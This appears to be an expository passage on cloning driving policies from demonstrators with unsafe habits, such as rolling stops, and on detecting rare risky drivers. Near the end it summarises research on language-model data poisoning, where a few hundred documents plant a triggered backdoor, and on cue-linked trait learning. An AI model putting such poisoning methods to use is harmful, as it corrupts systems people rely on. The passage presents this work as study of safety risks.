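Suppose fifty of the hundred drivers in the running example are hurried and fifty are leisurely, and ten in each group habitually roll through stop signs. Each driver's recordings include 200 stop signs and 2,000 choices of whether to go faster than surrounding traffic. Hurried drivers choose to go faster 80% of the time and leisurely drivers 20%.

A mixture of two policies will settle on the split that most improves its fit, provided that EM finds it. Splitting the drivers by hurry raises the average log-probability of a speed choice by 0.193. Splitting them by habit raises that of a stop-sign decision by 0.185. The two differences are almost equally sharp, but the data contain ten times as many speed choices, so hurry wins by about ten to one. The result is:

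| Group found | Drivers | Habitual rollers | Goes faster than traffic | Rolls through signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 50 | 10 | 80% | 13.6% |
| Leisurely | 50 | 10 | 20% | 13.6% |

The two styles separate nearly perfectly. A hurried driver goes faster about 1,600 times and a leisurely one about 400 times, give or take 18. But a policy cloned from either group rolls through exactly as many stop signs as one cloned from all hundred drivers. Most people reviewing both would probably keep the leisurely group, which would discard half the data without making the policy any safer at stop signs.

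The grouping depends on how sharply a trait divides people, multiplied by how often it shows. Speed, route, type of car and whether a robot's operator is left-handed show all the time, while rare habits need far more data. *TRACK* (2026), a study of racing games, describes earlier work that sorted ordinary road trips into three styles distinguished by speed, braking and acceleration. *CUSP* (2026) aims to reduce the information about speed and location that leaks into estimates of driving style. Removing a known distraction can help, but the next most conspicuous difference may be just as harmless. With k-means, the grouping also depends on which measurements are chosen. Six that depend on speed will usually outweigh one that records stopping, and if none records stopping, the algorithm cannot find that habit.

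In the example, the best fit with four groups separates the habitual rollers among both the hurried and the leisurely drivers. With three groups, it separates them in only one of those halves, so ten of the twenty stay hidden in the other. According to *Quantifying and Modeling Driving Styles in Trajectory Forecasting* (2025), most research on driving style uses two or three categories. Real drivers also differ in many more than two ways. Ten independent yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 combinations, far more than the number of drivers. A model that crosses separate traits, as Zhu and colleagues' does with rewards and temperatures, needs fewer parameters, but someone has to choose which traits to cross.

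Statistical criteria can suggest how many groups to use by weighing fit against the number of parameters, but researchers often choose a different number. *Driving style diversity in highway weaving areas* merged the seven clusters these criteria favoured among 12,707 vehicles filmed by drone into three, partly to match the categories that other studies use. Xu and colleagues kept four clusters, although six scored slightly higher, because four were easier to interpret. These choices are sensible for describing traffic, but merging similar clusters can easily hide a group that differs only at stop signs.

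Even the four-group solution doesn't settle which drivers the policy should not imitate. Two of its groups roll through 2% of stop signs and two roll through 60%, but the fit would be the same if stopping were the dangerous act, so someone has to judge which behaviour is unsafe. *HAD-Gen* (2025) labels its clusters cautious, normal or aggressive according to how much of their driving counts as high-risk, which works for the risks that its measure covers. *Driving Style Recognition Like an Expert Using Semantic Privileged Information* (2025) first removes extreme cases of car-following by rule, then looks for moderate driving in the densest part of the remaining data, on the grounds that moderate drivers are usually the majority. In a town where most people roll through stop signs, that reasoning would classify rolling through them as moderate.

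## When most demonstrators share the unsafe habit

So far, the careful drivers at the stop sign have outnumbered the habitual ones by four to one. That made it safe to assume that the average person does better than chance, or that the larger cluster should be copied. Now suppose that eighty of the hundred drivers have the habit, and the other twenty are careful drivers who roll through 2% of the time.

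### Eighty drivers who roll through

With two actions, ILEED can compare two explanations of the recordings, that stopping is right and that rolling through is right, because it has no mirror-image solution that fits equally well. The comparison uses the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigned to the drivers' actual choices. Values closer to zero mean a better fit.

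Take one round, in which each driver approaches one stop sign, and let the habitual drivers roll through 60% of the time, as before. If stopping is right, ILEED can predict the careful drivers' 2% exactly, for an average of 0.02 ln 0.02 + 0.98 ln 0.98 = −0.098 each. Because of its 50% ceiling, it has to treat the habitual drivers as tossing a coin, which gives ln 0.5 = −0.693 each. The total is

20 × (−0.098) + 80 × (−0.693) = −57.4.

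If rolling through is right, ILEED can match the habitual drivers exactly but has to treat the careful ones as tossing a coin:

20 × (−0.693) + 80 × (0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = −67.7.

Stopping fits better, even though four drivers in five usually roll through. The table repeats the calculation for stronger habits and adds an ordinary clone for comparison:

| Habitual drivers roll through | Fit if stopping is right | Fit if rolling is right | ILEED's choice | Clone's rolling rate | Clone's most probable action |
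|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −57.4 | −67.7 | Stop | 48.4% | Stop |
| 70% | −57.4 | −62.7 | Stop | 56.4% | Roll |
| 80% | −57.4 | −53.9 | Roll | 64.4% | Roll |
| 90% | −57.4 | −39.9 | Roll | 72.4% | Roll |

ILEED switches to rolling when the habitual drivers' rate passes about 77%. The switch comes at 62% for a clone that takes its most probable action, and also under the crowdsourcing assumption that the average worker beats chance. ILEED switches later because it also takes account of how consistent people are. Explaining a careful driver's behaviour improves the fit by 0.595 per approach over treating the driver as a coin toss. Explaining a driver who rolls 60% of the time improves it by only 0.020, so one careful driver counts for as much as thirty of these. At that rate, four careful drivers among 96 habitual ones would be enough to make stopping the better explanation. But a driver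 who rolls 90% of the time adds 0.368, so twenty careful drivers can't outweigh eighty of these. If the habitual drivers rolled 98% of the time, they would be as consistent as the careful ones, and ILEED would follow the larger group.

This makes unsafe habits hard to find, since people tend to perform habits consistently. If the eighty habitual drivers roll through 90% of stop signs, ILEED gives them an expertise of at least 0.8 and gives the twenty careful drivers zero. Dropping the lowest-scoring demonstrators would therefore remove the careful drivers. The learned policy would roll through at least 90% of stop signs, compared with 72.4% for a clone that ignores reliability. More recordings of the same drivers would increase the program's confidence in the wrong answer. Over 200 approaches each, the log-likelihood gap in favour of rolling grows from 17.5 to about 3,500.

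The result depends on the two-action model. With the ten braking levels of the earlier example, ILEED's best fit is again the clone, whether the habitual drivers roll through 60% or 90% of signs. IRLEED, with the same light penalty as before, would again average the drivers' values. Its policy would roll through 39% of signs in the 60% case and 73% in the 90% case.

### Sampling from a clone as a vote

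Designers can also change a clone's behaviour after training, through a setting called the temperature. If the clone gives action $a$ the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$, sampling at temperature $\tau$ uses

$$\pi_\tau(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b \pi(b\mid s)^{1/\tau}}.$$

A temperature of 1 does not change the probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the more probable actions, and near zero the policy always takes the most probable one. Since a clone's probabilities are averages over its demonstrators, lowering the temperature amounts to a vote in which each person splits their vote among the actions in proportion to how often they take them. In the original example, with eighty careful drivers, a temperature of 0.5 cuts the clone's rolling rate from 13.6% to 2.4%. If those eighty drivers instead roll 90% of the time, the same temperature raises the clone's rate from 72.4% to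 87.3%.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied when such a vote lets a model outperform everyone it learned from. They prove that a perfect clone sampled at a temperature of 1 can't do so if every demonstrator is equally likely to supply the data in each state, because its average reward is then the average of theirs. At a low enough temperature it can, provided that the most probable actions earn more than the best demonstrator does. This holds, for example, for a single demonstrator who mixes a perfect policy with uniformly random actions, which is the same kind of noise that ILEED assumes. It also holds for a group of specialists who each act perfectly in their own area and randomly elsewhere.

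They tested this by training three chess models on games from the site Lichess, using only players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 respectively. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models played at a rating of around 1,500, well above anyone in their training data. For the 1,000 model, lowering the temperature from 1 raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, with much larger gains in a few positions. This pattern would be expected if the vote mostly removes occasional blunders. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that blunders can identify a player, which also suggests that many blunders are personal, so different players' blunders would tend to cancel out.

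The 1,500 model did not outperform its players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a player rated 1,500 with added noise, but a player rated 1,500 does not resemble a noisy 2,000. They found that moves in common positions varied less in the 1,500 dataset than in the other two, which supports this explanation but doesn't establish it. If stronger players share their remaining weaknesses, a vote would keep those weaknesses.

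A successor study, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), made the errors independent by design. It invented a world of fictional people and places and simulated experts who each knew only part of it. When an expert didn't know a fact, the simulation substituted a random false one. The researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, on text by these experts. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but did little better than a single expert at a temperature of 1. Because the errors were random, few experts gave the same false answer, so the correct answer could be the most common one even when only a fifth of the experts knew it.

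Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, and a vote may then fail. A model can still do better than its sources if people contribute more on the subjects they know well, as lawyers do on questions of law. With eighty drivers who roll through stop signs 90% of the time, stopping would become the clone's most probable action only if each careful driver supplied more than 3.3 times as many stop-sign recordings as each habitual driver. There is little reason to expect this, since drivers' routes determine how many stop signs they meet.

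Adding voters doesn't fix a shared error. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a group grows, the majority's error rate approaches the chance that a shared factor makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right. If that happens on 15% of questions, the error rate approaches 15%. Milder correlation only reduces the benefit of adding voters. With a correlation of 0.1 between voters, the vote share of 100 voters is about as steady as that of nine independent ones, and no number of them would match more than ten.

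Voting among language models provides an example. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

### Habits that most drivers share

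Rolling through stop signs is common enough that most demonstrators could share the habit. For NBC Connecticut's *Reckless on our Roads*, journalists filmed more than 2,300 vehicles at five junctions and found that about 24% stopped fully, 71% rolled and 5.5% did not stop at all. In Bicycle Colorado's *Driver Behavior Study*, nearly half of drivers treated stop signs as give-way signs. Its organisers, a cycling group and a traffic-camera company, studied 37 stop signs at sites where communities had raised safety concerns, and used the results to argue for automated enforcement.

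The habit is old. Chicago magazine cites a 1968 study in Berkeley, California, in which only 14% of drivers stopped fully when no cross traffic forced them to. It also describes John Trinkaus's repeated counts at one junction, where the share of full stops fell from 37% in 1979 to 3% in his last survey.

These surveys count vehicles, not how often each driver stops, so they can't show whether a careful minority exists. If eighty drivers rolled through 60% of the time and twenty careful drivers did so 2% of the time, the overall rate would be 48.4%, close to the Colorado figure. If the eighty rolled through 90% of the time, the rate would be 72.4%, not far from Connecticut's 76%. ILEED would choose stopping in the first case and rolling in the second. But the same totals could come from drivers who all roll through about equally often. Then there would be no careful group to find, and identifying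 the drivers would not help.

Speeding is similar. According to the Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* (2025), 43% of cars exceeded the limit on 30 mph roads in 2024, as did 44% on motorways and 76% at the English sites with a 20 mph limit. All these figures come from places where nothing forces drivers to slow down, and the department warns that its 20 mph sites are not typical of 20 mph roads. But on roads like those sites, a clone that followed the majority in whether to obey the limit would speed every time.

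Regulators have dealt with both behaviours in automated cars, though neither case shows that a car learned them by cloning. In January 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because its Full Self-Driving (Beta) software could take them through an all-way stop without stopping, according to NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator. This was a deliberate feature, which Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* traces to a particular software version. It let cars pass through at up to 5.6 mph. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* lists seven conditions for it, including that the feature was switched on in the settings, the car detected no moving cars or pedestrians nearby, and every road at the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less. Tesla removed the feature in a software update. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that Tesla's chief executive, Elon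 Musk, said there had been "no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the way was clear.

A year later Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the beta software. According to Fortune (2023), the regulator's examples again included failing to stop completely, as well as driving straight from a turn-only lane, and the software did not always follow speed limits.

Tesla's later software is closer to cloning. Tesla's *Article 39* describes the software's core as a neural network that imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans". At a demonstration of version 12 reported by InsideEVs, Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said only 0.5% of people in Tesla's data actually stop at stop signs. Musk said the company had specially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted. During the same drive, the car slowed at one stop sign but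 crossed the painted line without stopping. One drive can't show why, but Musk's account suggests that Tesla did not expect ordinary human driving to teach the system to stop.

The case about school zones is newer and less clear. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition, received in September, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed near schools. The petitioner linked to three videos, and the file lists no crashes. NHTSA opened a review of an estimated 1,000 vehicles in October, and Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) reported that the agency had not decided whether to grant a full investigation. Neither source gives a cause. The cars might have learned to speed from people who do, or they might have missed the sign or failed to recognise that the lower limit was in force.

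### Adding a few trusted ratings

Research on crowdsourcing has considered unreliable workers who may also collude, a harsher assumption than a bad habit, but many of its methods still need a reliable majority. Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, estimate workers' skills from how often pairs of them agree, discarding the most extreme estimates at each step so that a few dishonest workers can't distort the result. They assume that most workers fit the standard model. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* can in principle separate honest workers from dishonest ones even when the honest workers are a minority, though with two possible answers it needs more than four honest workers. To tell which group is honest, it also needs either an honest majority or one worker who is already trusted.

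Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, replace the trusted worker with a manager who rates a few items personally. The workers rate the quality of items on a scale from 0 to 1, and the manager wants to pick out the best ones. The symbols in their main theorem are:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $n$ | Number of workers, and also of items |
| $\alpha$ | Share of workers who are reliable |
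| $\beta$ | Share of items that the manager wants to keep |
| $\epsilon$ | Loss of average quality that the manager will accept |
| $k$ | Number of items that each worker rates |
| $k_0$ | Number of items that the manager rates |

The theorem promises that, with a probability of at least 99%, the manager can find $\beta n$ items whose average quality is at most $\epsilon$ below that of the best $\beta n$, provided that

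$$k\ \ge\ \frac{C}{\beta\,\alpha^3\epsilon^4}\qquad\text{and}\qquad k_0\ \ge\ \frac{C'\,\ln\!\big(1/(\alpha\beta\epsilon)\big)}{\beta\,\epsilon^2},$$

where $C$ and $C'$ are constants that the theorem leaves unspecified. The share of reliable workers can be well below half, and the others may answer however they like, even with full knowledge of how the reliable ones behave. Neither requirement grows with $n$, so the manager's work stays the same however large the dataset.

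The manager has to rate some items because the workers' ratings alone may not show which workers are reliable. Suppose a fifth of the workers are reliable and the rest form four groups of the same size, each of which copies the reliable workers' pattern of ratings but shuffles which items get them. All five groups would have the same level of internal agreement and the same number of random errors. The data would then support five accounts of which items are best equally well, and more ratings from the workers wouldn't favour any of them. The manager's own ratings break the tie, because only the reliable group will consistently agree with them. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the workers are reliable, there is room for at most $1/\alpha$ separate groups as large as theirs, so a modest number of checks can be enough. LEOS-IL consults an expert for the same reason.

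Finding the groups is harder than choosing between them, because two workers may never have rated the same item. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore estimate which items each worker would put in the top $\beta$. Their program searches for lists that match the recorded ratings, with a constraint that favours few distinct patterns across the workers. It then scores each worker's list against the manager's ratings, averages the $\alpha n$ best lists and turns the average into a final selection.

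With $\alpha=0.2$, $\beta=0.5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the guarantee requires 2.5 million ratings from each worker and about 900 from the manager, ignoring constant factors. The researchers think the worker requirement is probably higher than necessary, and they show that the manager requirement is close to the minimum when $\alpha$ is no larger than $\beta$. The theorem is therefore more useful as proof that a reliable minority can be enough than as a guide to how much data to collect.

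It also makes assumptions that recordings of behaviour may not satisfy. The manager assigns items to workers at random, whereas drivers choose their own routes and never rate the alternatives they didn't take. The reliable workers must make independent errors. They can use a different scale from the manager's, but for every pair of items where the manager thinks one is clearly better, each of them must on average think so too. If there were five unsafe habits, and 80% of drivers had each one independently of the others, only 0.03% of drivers would be free of all five. A method could look for a different reliable group for each kind of situation, but it would need trusted ratings in every kind. Safe imitation algorithms that learn from labelled examples also depend on this sort of outside judgement.

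The manager also has to be free of the habit. If 80% of drivers regard rolling stops as normal, a manager chosen at random from them probably does too. Musk and the regulator disagreed about whether Tesla's rolling stop was safe, and either could have served as the manager. Steinhardt and colleagues define an item's quality by the manager's own ratings, so a manager who approves of rolling stops would get a dataset that contains them.

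## When the unsafe behaviour is rare

An unsafe habit can be rare in three ways. Few demonstrators may have it. Those who have it may seldom show it, like a driver who reads messages at the wheel but only occasionally misses a stop sign because of it. Or the state that triggers it, such as a flooded underpass, may seldom occur. The amount of data needed to find the habit depends heavily on which of these applies.

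### How many observations it takes

Suppose a program has to decide whether a driver does something unsafe at a high rate $p$ or a low rate $q$. Each approach to a stop sign changes the odds. If the driver does the unsafe thing, the odds of the high rate are multiplied by $p/q$, and if not, by $(1-p)/(1-q)$. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. For a driver whose rate really is $p$, the average gain per approach is

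$$D(p\,\|\,q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The number of approaches needed for an expected likelihood ratio of $R$ to 1, measured on the log scale, is therefore

$$n\approx\frac{\ln R}{D(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

For the running example's rates of 60% and 2%, $D$ is 1.68, so reaching a ratio of 20 to 1, which has a natural logarithm of 3.0, takes about two approaches. For rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, $D$ is 0.0014, and reaching the same ratio takes about 2,100 approaches, even if the program knows both rates exactly.

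Those 2,100 approaches contain about two unsafe events on average. Each event multiplies the odds by ten, while an uneventful approach lowers them by only 0.09%, so the program mostly has to wait for events. If both rates were ten times lower, it would wait ten times as long. The wait also varies a lot, and 12% of the higher-rate drivers would still have no unsafe events after 2,100 approaches. Clearing a lower-rate driver takes even longer, with about 4,500 approaches needed to reach odds of 20 to 1 in the driver's favour.

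A habit that few people have is much easier to find if they show it often. If one driver in 10,000 rolls through 60% of stop signs and the rest roll through 2%, about seven approaches to a stop sign are typically enough to identify that driver with 95% confidence, provided that the program counts rolling stops. When the situation that triggers a habit is rare, the number of encounters needed stays the same, but collecting them takes longer. At one encounter a month, two take two months and 2,100 take 175 years.

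### Screening ten thousand drivers

Suppose that 10,000 drivers each supply 500 approaches to stop signs. Two per cent of them read messages at the wheel, and they drive through a sign at speed once in 1,000 approaches. The others do so once in 10,000. The expected results are:

| Events in 500 approaches | Message readers | Other drivers | Chance that such a driver reads messages |
|---|---|---|---|
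| None | 121 | 9,322 | 1.3% |
| One | 61 | 466 | 12% |
| Two or more | 18 | 12 | 60% |

About 61% of the message readers have no recorded events. A driver with one event is far more likely to be an ordinary driver who made a mistake, because ordinary drivers are so numerous. Flagging only drivers with two or more events raises the chance that a flagged driver is a message reader, but it misses 182 of the 200 message readers.

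Finding all 200 message readers would not help the clone much either. Removing them would lower its rate of unsafe events from 1.18 to 1.00 per 10,000 approaches, because 490 of the roughly 590 events in the recordings come from the other drivers. When unsafe events are this rare and spread across so many drivers, changing how the policy behaves at stop signs matters more than choosing its demonstrators.

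A driver who occasionally behaves unsafely can still have a clean record. If a driver's true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ approaches without an event is $(1-p)^n$, or roughly $e^{-np}$, which falls to 5% when $np$ is about 3. After $n$ clean approaches, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate is therefore about $3/n$ (the rule of three). For 500 approaches, the limit is 6 in 1,000, six times the message readers' actual rate of 1 in 1,000. Ruling out that rate takes 3,000 clean approaches, or five months at twenty stop signs a day.

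Records of real drivers are also unstable. Engström, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Behavior-based Predictive Safety Analytics*, used data from SHRP 2, a US study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,500 people. They classified as high-risk the roughly one quarter of drivers who accounted for 80% of the total rate of crashes and near-crashes over three months. In the next three months, only 40% of these drivers were high-risk again, while 18% of the drivers who had been low-risk became high-risk. The classification therefore carries some information about a driver, but most of the drivers it marked as high-risk would have lost the label within a few months.

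The harm a false flag does to a person depends on who sees it. If an organisation only leaves that person's recordings out of a training set, it loses some data. If the flag reaches an employer or an insurer, the person could lose a job or pay a higher premium. *Decision-adjusted driver risk predictive models using kinematics information* (Mao, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes how to weigh the harm from each kind of mistake when deciding whom to flag. A flag with a 12% chance of being right is worthwhile only if missing a risky driver is nearly eight times as bad as flagging a safe one. That may be true when the only consequence is some lost data, but it is much harder to justify when someone's job is at stake. The person flagged would also struggle to prove the flag wrong, since that could take thousands more approaches.

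### Why one score hides rare events

The screening calculation assumes the program can identify which events to count. A model that gives each demonstrator a single expertise score has to find them among everything else the person did. Suppose one such model, ILEED, has 10,000 decisions from one driver, each with two possible actions. One dangerous event lowers the driver's expertise score by about 0.0002. If the driver also makes harmless slips in 2% of decisions, chance variation in the number of slips typically moves the score by about 0.0028, fourteen times as much as the dangerous event does.

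Ordinary behaviour also outweighs the rare unsafe behaviour when the program compares drivers. Over 500 stop signs, the tenfold difference between message readers and other drivers adds only 0.7 to the expected log-likelihood ratio. If one driver slips in 3% of the other 9,500 decisions and another in 2%, that difference adds 21. So the model will mostly rank people by how often they slip in ordinary driving. LEOS-IL's first stage mislabelled many pairs when expertise ranged from 0.05 to 0.15, and the differences here are far smaller.

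Behavioural cloning has the same imbalance. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) points out that the cloning objective gives every state–action pair equal weight. A state that makes up a millionth of the recordings therefore has almost no influence on training, so the clone may fail to learn the right behaviour there even if every demonstrator acted correctly.

### Getting more evidence

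Pooling data across demonstrators can help when each person has few events. *Use ADAS Data to Predict Near-Miss Events* (2025) does this with a group-based model of 354 fleet drivers in Ireland, who covered 8.1 million kilometres in a year. Their vehicles logged harsh braking, speeding and warnings from driver-assistance cameras, which the researchers totalled by week. The drivers received feedback and attended coaching every quarter, so their behaviour may have changed during the study.

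Pooling can show that risky drivers exist without showing who they are. In the screening example, 30 drivers have two or more events, whereas about 17 would if everyone had the same rate. That is good evidence that the drivers differ, and a larger dataset could be used to estimate the two rates and the share of message readers. But the 12% in the table above is the result when all three are already known, so better estimates would not improve it. To say more about an individual, a model has to use that person's other behaviour, for example by assuming that people who miss stop signs also miss red lights.

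Another remedy is to oversample the states that trigger the habit. Recording more approaches to stop signs and fewer hours of motorway driving would provide new evidence about each driver. Giving existing recordings more weight would not, because it adds no new events. Extra weight can help a clone learn how to act in a rare state, but if the recordings of that state show the unsafe habit, the clone will learn the habit better too.

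Simulators can produce the trigger on demand. If an unsafe driver would enter a flooded underpass 60% of the time and a careful driver 2% of the time, two or three simulated floods would usually separate them, with no need to wait years for real ones. A simulator is much less useful for identifying the message reader, which would still take about 2,100 approaches. People may also leave their phones alone when they know researchers are watching, or take more risks because a simulated crash can't hurt them.

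### Near misses as substitutes for crashes

Crashes are rare even in very large studies. According to Engström and colleagues, SHRP 2 recorded about 2,000 crashes in over 30 million miles of driving, or roughly one every 15,000 miles. It also recorded about 7,000 near-crashes. If near-crashes predicted crashes well, researchers could identify dangerous drivers much sooner.

In *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) used data from an earlier study of 100 instrumented cars to test whether drivers with more near-crashes also have more crashes. They counted a near-crash whenever someone had to brake or swerve close to the vehicle's limits to avoid a crash. In their model, a driver's expected number of crashes rises by 23% with each additional near-crash, from 0.10 over the study for a driver with none to 0.28 for a driver with five.

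But drivers reacted in 95% of near-crashes and only 66% of crashes. When the conflict was with the vehicle ahead, they reacted in all 377 near-crashes but in only 5 of 14 crashes. This is partly a matter of definition, since a near-crash requires somebody to take evasive action. A driver who follows too closely but watches the road may have many near-crashes, while one who is reading a message may not brake at all, and so may have few near-crashes before a crash.

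Guo and colleagues also found that estimating risk from crashes and near-crashes together, rather than from crashes alone, gave more precise estimates but consistently understated how dangerous each factor was. They still considered near-crashes useful in studies with few crashes, because any factor found to be dangerous would be at least as dangerous as estimated. However, Jonasson's *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* applied two statistical methods to the same 100-car data, and both found a severe discrepancy between near-crashes and crashes in which a car runs into the vehicle in front.

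Predictions for individual drivers show the same weakness. Engström and colleagues used driving style, personality questionnaires and other personal details to predict which of 738 drivers had been in at least one crash or near-crash. Their model identified 72% of those drivers, and 64% of the people it flagged had been in one. That is only slightly better than flagging people at random, because the published figures imply that about 56% of all the drivers had been in one. For crashes alone, the same type of model identified none of the drivers who had crashed. It still classified about 80% of people correctly, because it labelled almost everyone safe and most people had not crashed. The researchers suggest that the model had too few crashes to learn from, and that their measures captured aggressive driving better than inattention.

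Mao and colleagues had more success with 3,440 SHRP 2 drivers, of whom 810 had crashed. They counted how often each person braked, accelerated or turned hard. If the threshold for "hard" was too low, ordinary stops at traffic lights far outnumbered the risky events, and if it was too high, there were too few events to be informative. With the thresholds they chose, of the 5% of drivers rated riskiest, 64.5% had crashed, compared with 56.4% when the model used only questionnaires and background details. They chose the thresholds to maximise the 64.5% figure, so it would probably be lower for drivers outside the study.

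Across all drivers, adding the hard manoeuvres improved the model only slightly. It ranked a random driver who had crashed above a random driver who had not 74.2% of the time without them and 75.2% of the time with them. The rate of hard braking was the strongest predictor in the fuller model, but the number of hours driven during the study was almost as strong, so the model was partly identifying people who had spent more time driving and so had more chance to crash.

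How often people brake hard also depends on where they drive. Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, compared hard braking recorded through Google's Android Auto with police crash reports in California and Virginia. Stretches of road with more hard braking also had more crashes, and 18 times as many stretches had braking data as had crash data. At one busy merge between two Californian freeways, hard braking was more than 70 times as frequent as on the average Californian freeway. A careful person who commutes through that merge could easily look worse than a careless person on a quiet road. Hard braking is therefore better for identifying dangerous roads than dangerous drivers, unless the comparison accounts for the routes they drive.

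Grading near misses by severity may help. In *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026), researchers rated 2,000 SHRP 2 near-crashes by hand and concluded that near-crashes were useful for studying moderate- and high-severity events, but that more work was needed before using them to study extreme crashes.

Near misses can also be measured on a continuous scale, such as seconds left before a collision. The review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) explains that a count of near misses doesn't by itself show how likely a crash is. Extreme value theory estimates the likelihood of a crash by fitting a curve to the closest near misses and extending it to the point of collision. The method assumes that crashes lie on the same curve as near misses, which is doubtful when drivers brake in near-crashes but often don't in crashes.

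### Why a rare habit still matters to a clone

A clone that drives the same roads as its demonstrators and copies their average rate of unsafe events will cause about as many per mile as they did. But the same policy may run in thousands of cars. At the clone's rate of 1.18 events per 10,000 approaches, a fleet that makes 100,000 approaches a day would drive through about twelve stop signs a day at speed. A test of 1,000 approaches would have an 89% chance of including no such event.

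Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied this gap between testing and use. If use $i$ has probability $p_i$ of producing the unwanted behaviour, the chance of at least one occurrence in $n$ uses is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

A tester can measure the probability of the behaviour directly instead of waiting for it to occur. Jones and colleagues did this for language models, then estimated how the highest probabilities would grow as the number of queries increased. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. A driving policy also gives each action a probability, so the same approach could reveal a 1-in-10,000 action without 10,000 drives. However, the forecasts depend on the test cases resembling those in use. If the tests contain no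 flooded underpasses, the method can't forecast what the clone will do at one.

A fleet will meet such states far more often than any one demonstrator did. Suppose a person comes across a flooded underpass once in ten years. Ten thousand cars, each driving as much as that person, would together meet nearly three a day. If the training data include only five such encounters, and the driver went into the water in three of them, then under the averaging formula the clone has a 60% chance of doing the same, however carefully people drive elsewhere. A real neural network may do better or worse, depending on how it generalises from similar states.

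Experiments with language models also suggest that a large amount of good data may not cancel the effect of a few bad examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, added documents to the training data to make models produce gibberish after a particular phrase. About 250 documents were enough for every model they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. In another of their experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened the behaviour.

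*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) instead examines what proportion of incorrect examples a model can tolerate during fine-tuning before its performance or safety deteriorates. Proportion may be the right measure for a general decline in quality, but Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the number of examples matters more for a behaviour tied to a particular cue.

Clean data can even strengthen such a behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained models on examples that all contained the same cue and came from a source with an unwanted trait. In several experiments, these examples had little or no effect on their own. When the researchers added similar examples without the cue or the trait, the models began to show the trait whenever the cue was present. They suggest that the contrast with the clean examples allowed training to link the trait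 to the cue instead of to the task in general. The effect required a minimum number of bad examples, and it appeared in a small image classifier as well as in language models.

If driving policies learn in the same way, a clone could learn from careful recordings on ordinary roads to show a habit only on the industrial road. This has not been tested, and real habits are messier than the planted examples, which were consistent and had an obvious cue. But the possibility is a reason not to judge a suspect demonstrator's data only by what a policy learns from it alone, because the same recordings might have little effect in one training set and establish a habit in another.

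## When the unsafe habit goes with skill

The drivers who roll through stop signs may well be better than everyone else at the rest of their driving, rather than about as good, as we have assumed so far. Someone who has driven for years without a crash might no longer stop at empty junctions, and someone who can recover from a skid might take bends faster. Because such people act expertly in most states, a model that gives each demonstrator one expertise score will rank them near the top.

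Suppose stop signs make up one decision in a hundred. The eighty careful drivers roll through 2% of signs and make small mistakes in 5% of their other decisions. The twenty habitual drivers roll through 60% of signs but make mistakes in only 2% of their other decisions. Even if every rolling stop counts as a mistake, the habitual drivers act well 97.4% of the time and the careful ones 95.0%. An engineer who cloned the twenty highest-scoring drivers would get a policy that rolls through 60% of stop signs. Dropping the twenty lowest-scoring drivers would remove only careful ones, and the share of signs the clone rolls through would rise from 13.6% to 16.5%.

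ILEED does less damage because it uses its scores to weigh the evidence during training rather than to choose people. With two actions in every state and a single score per driver, its policy would roll through 12% to 14% of signs, depending on which of several equally good fits the program reached. If the habitual drivers were the clumsier group instead, with the 5% and 2% swapped, their habit would get less weight and the range would be 9% to 11%.

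### Race drivers on ordinary roads

In the early 1970s, many motoring enthusiasts assumed that skilled drivers were safe drivers. Evans's earlier *Driver behavior* (1991) quotes an editor of the magazine *Road & Track* who had long claimed that licensed racers were far safer than other people. NHTSA was considering a "Master Driver's License", which would have given privileges to drivers of proven skill.

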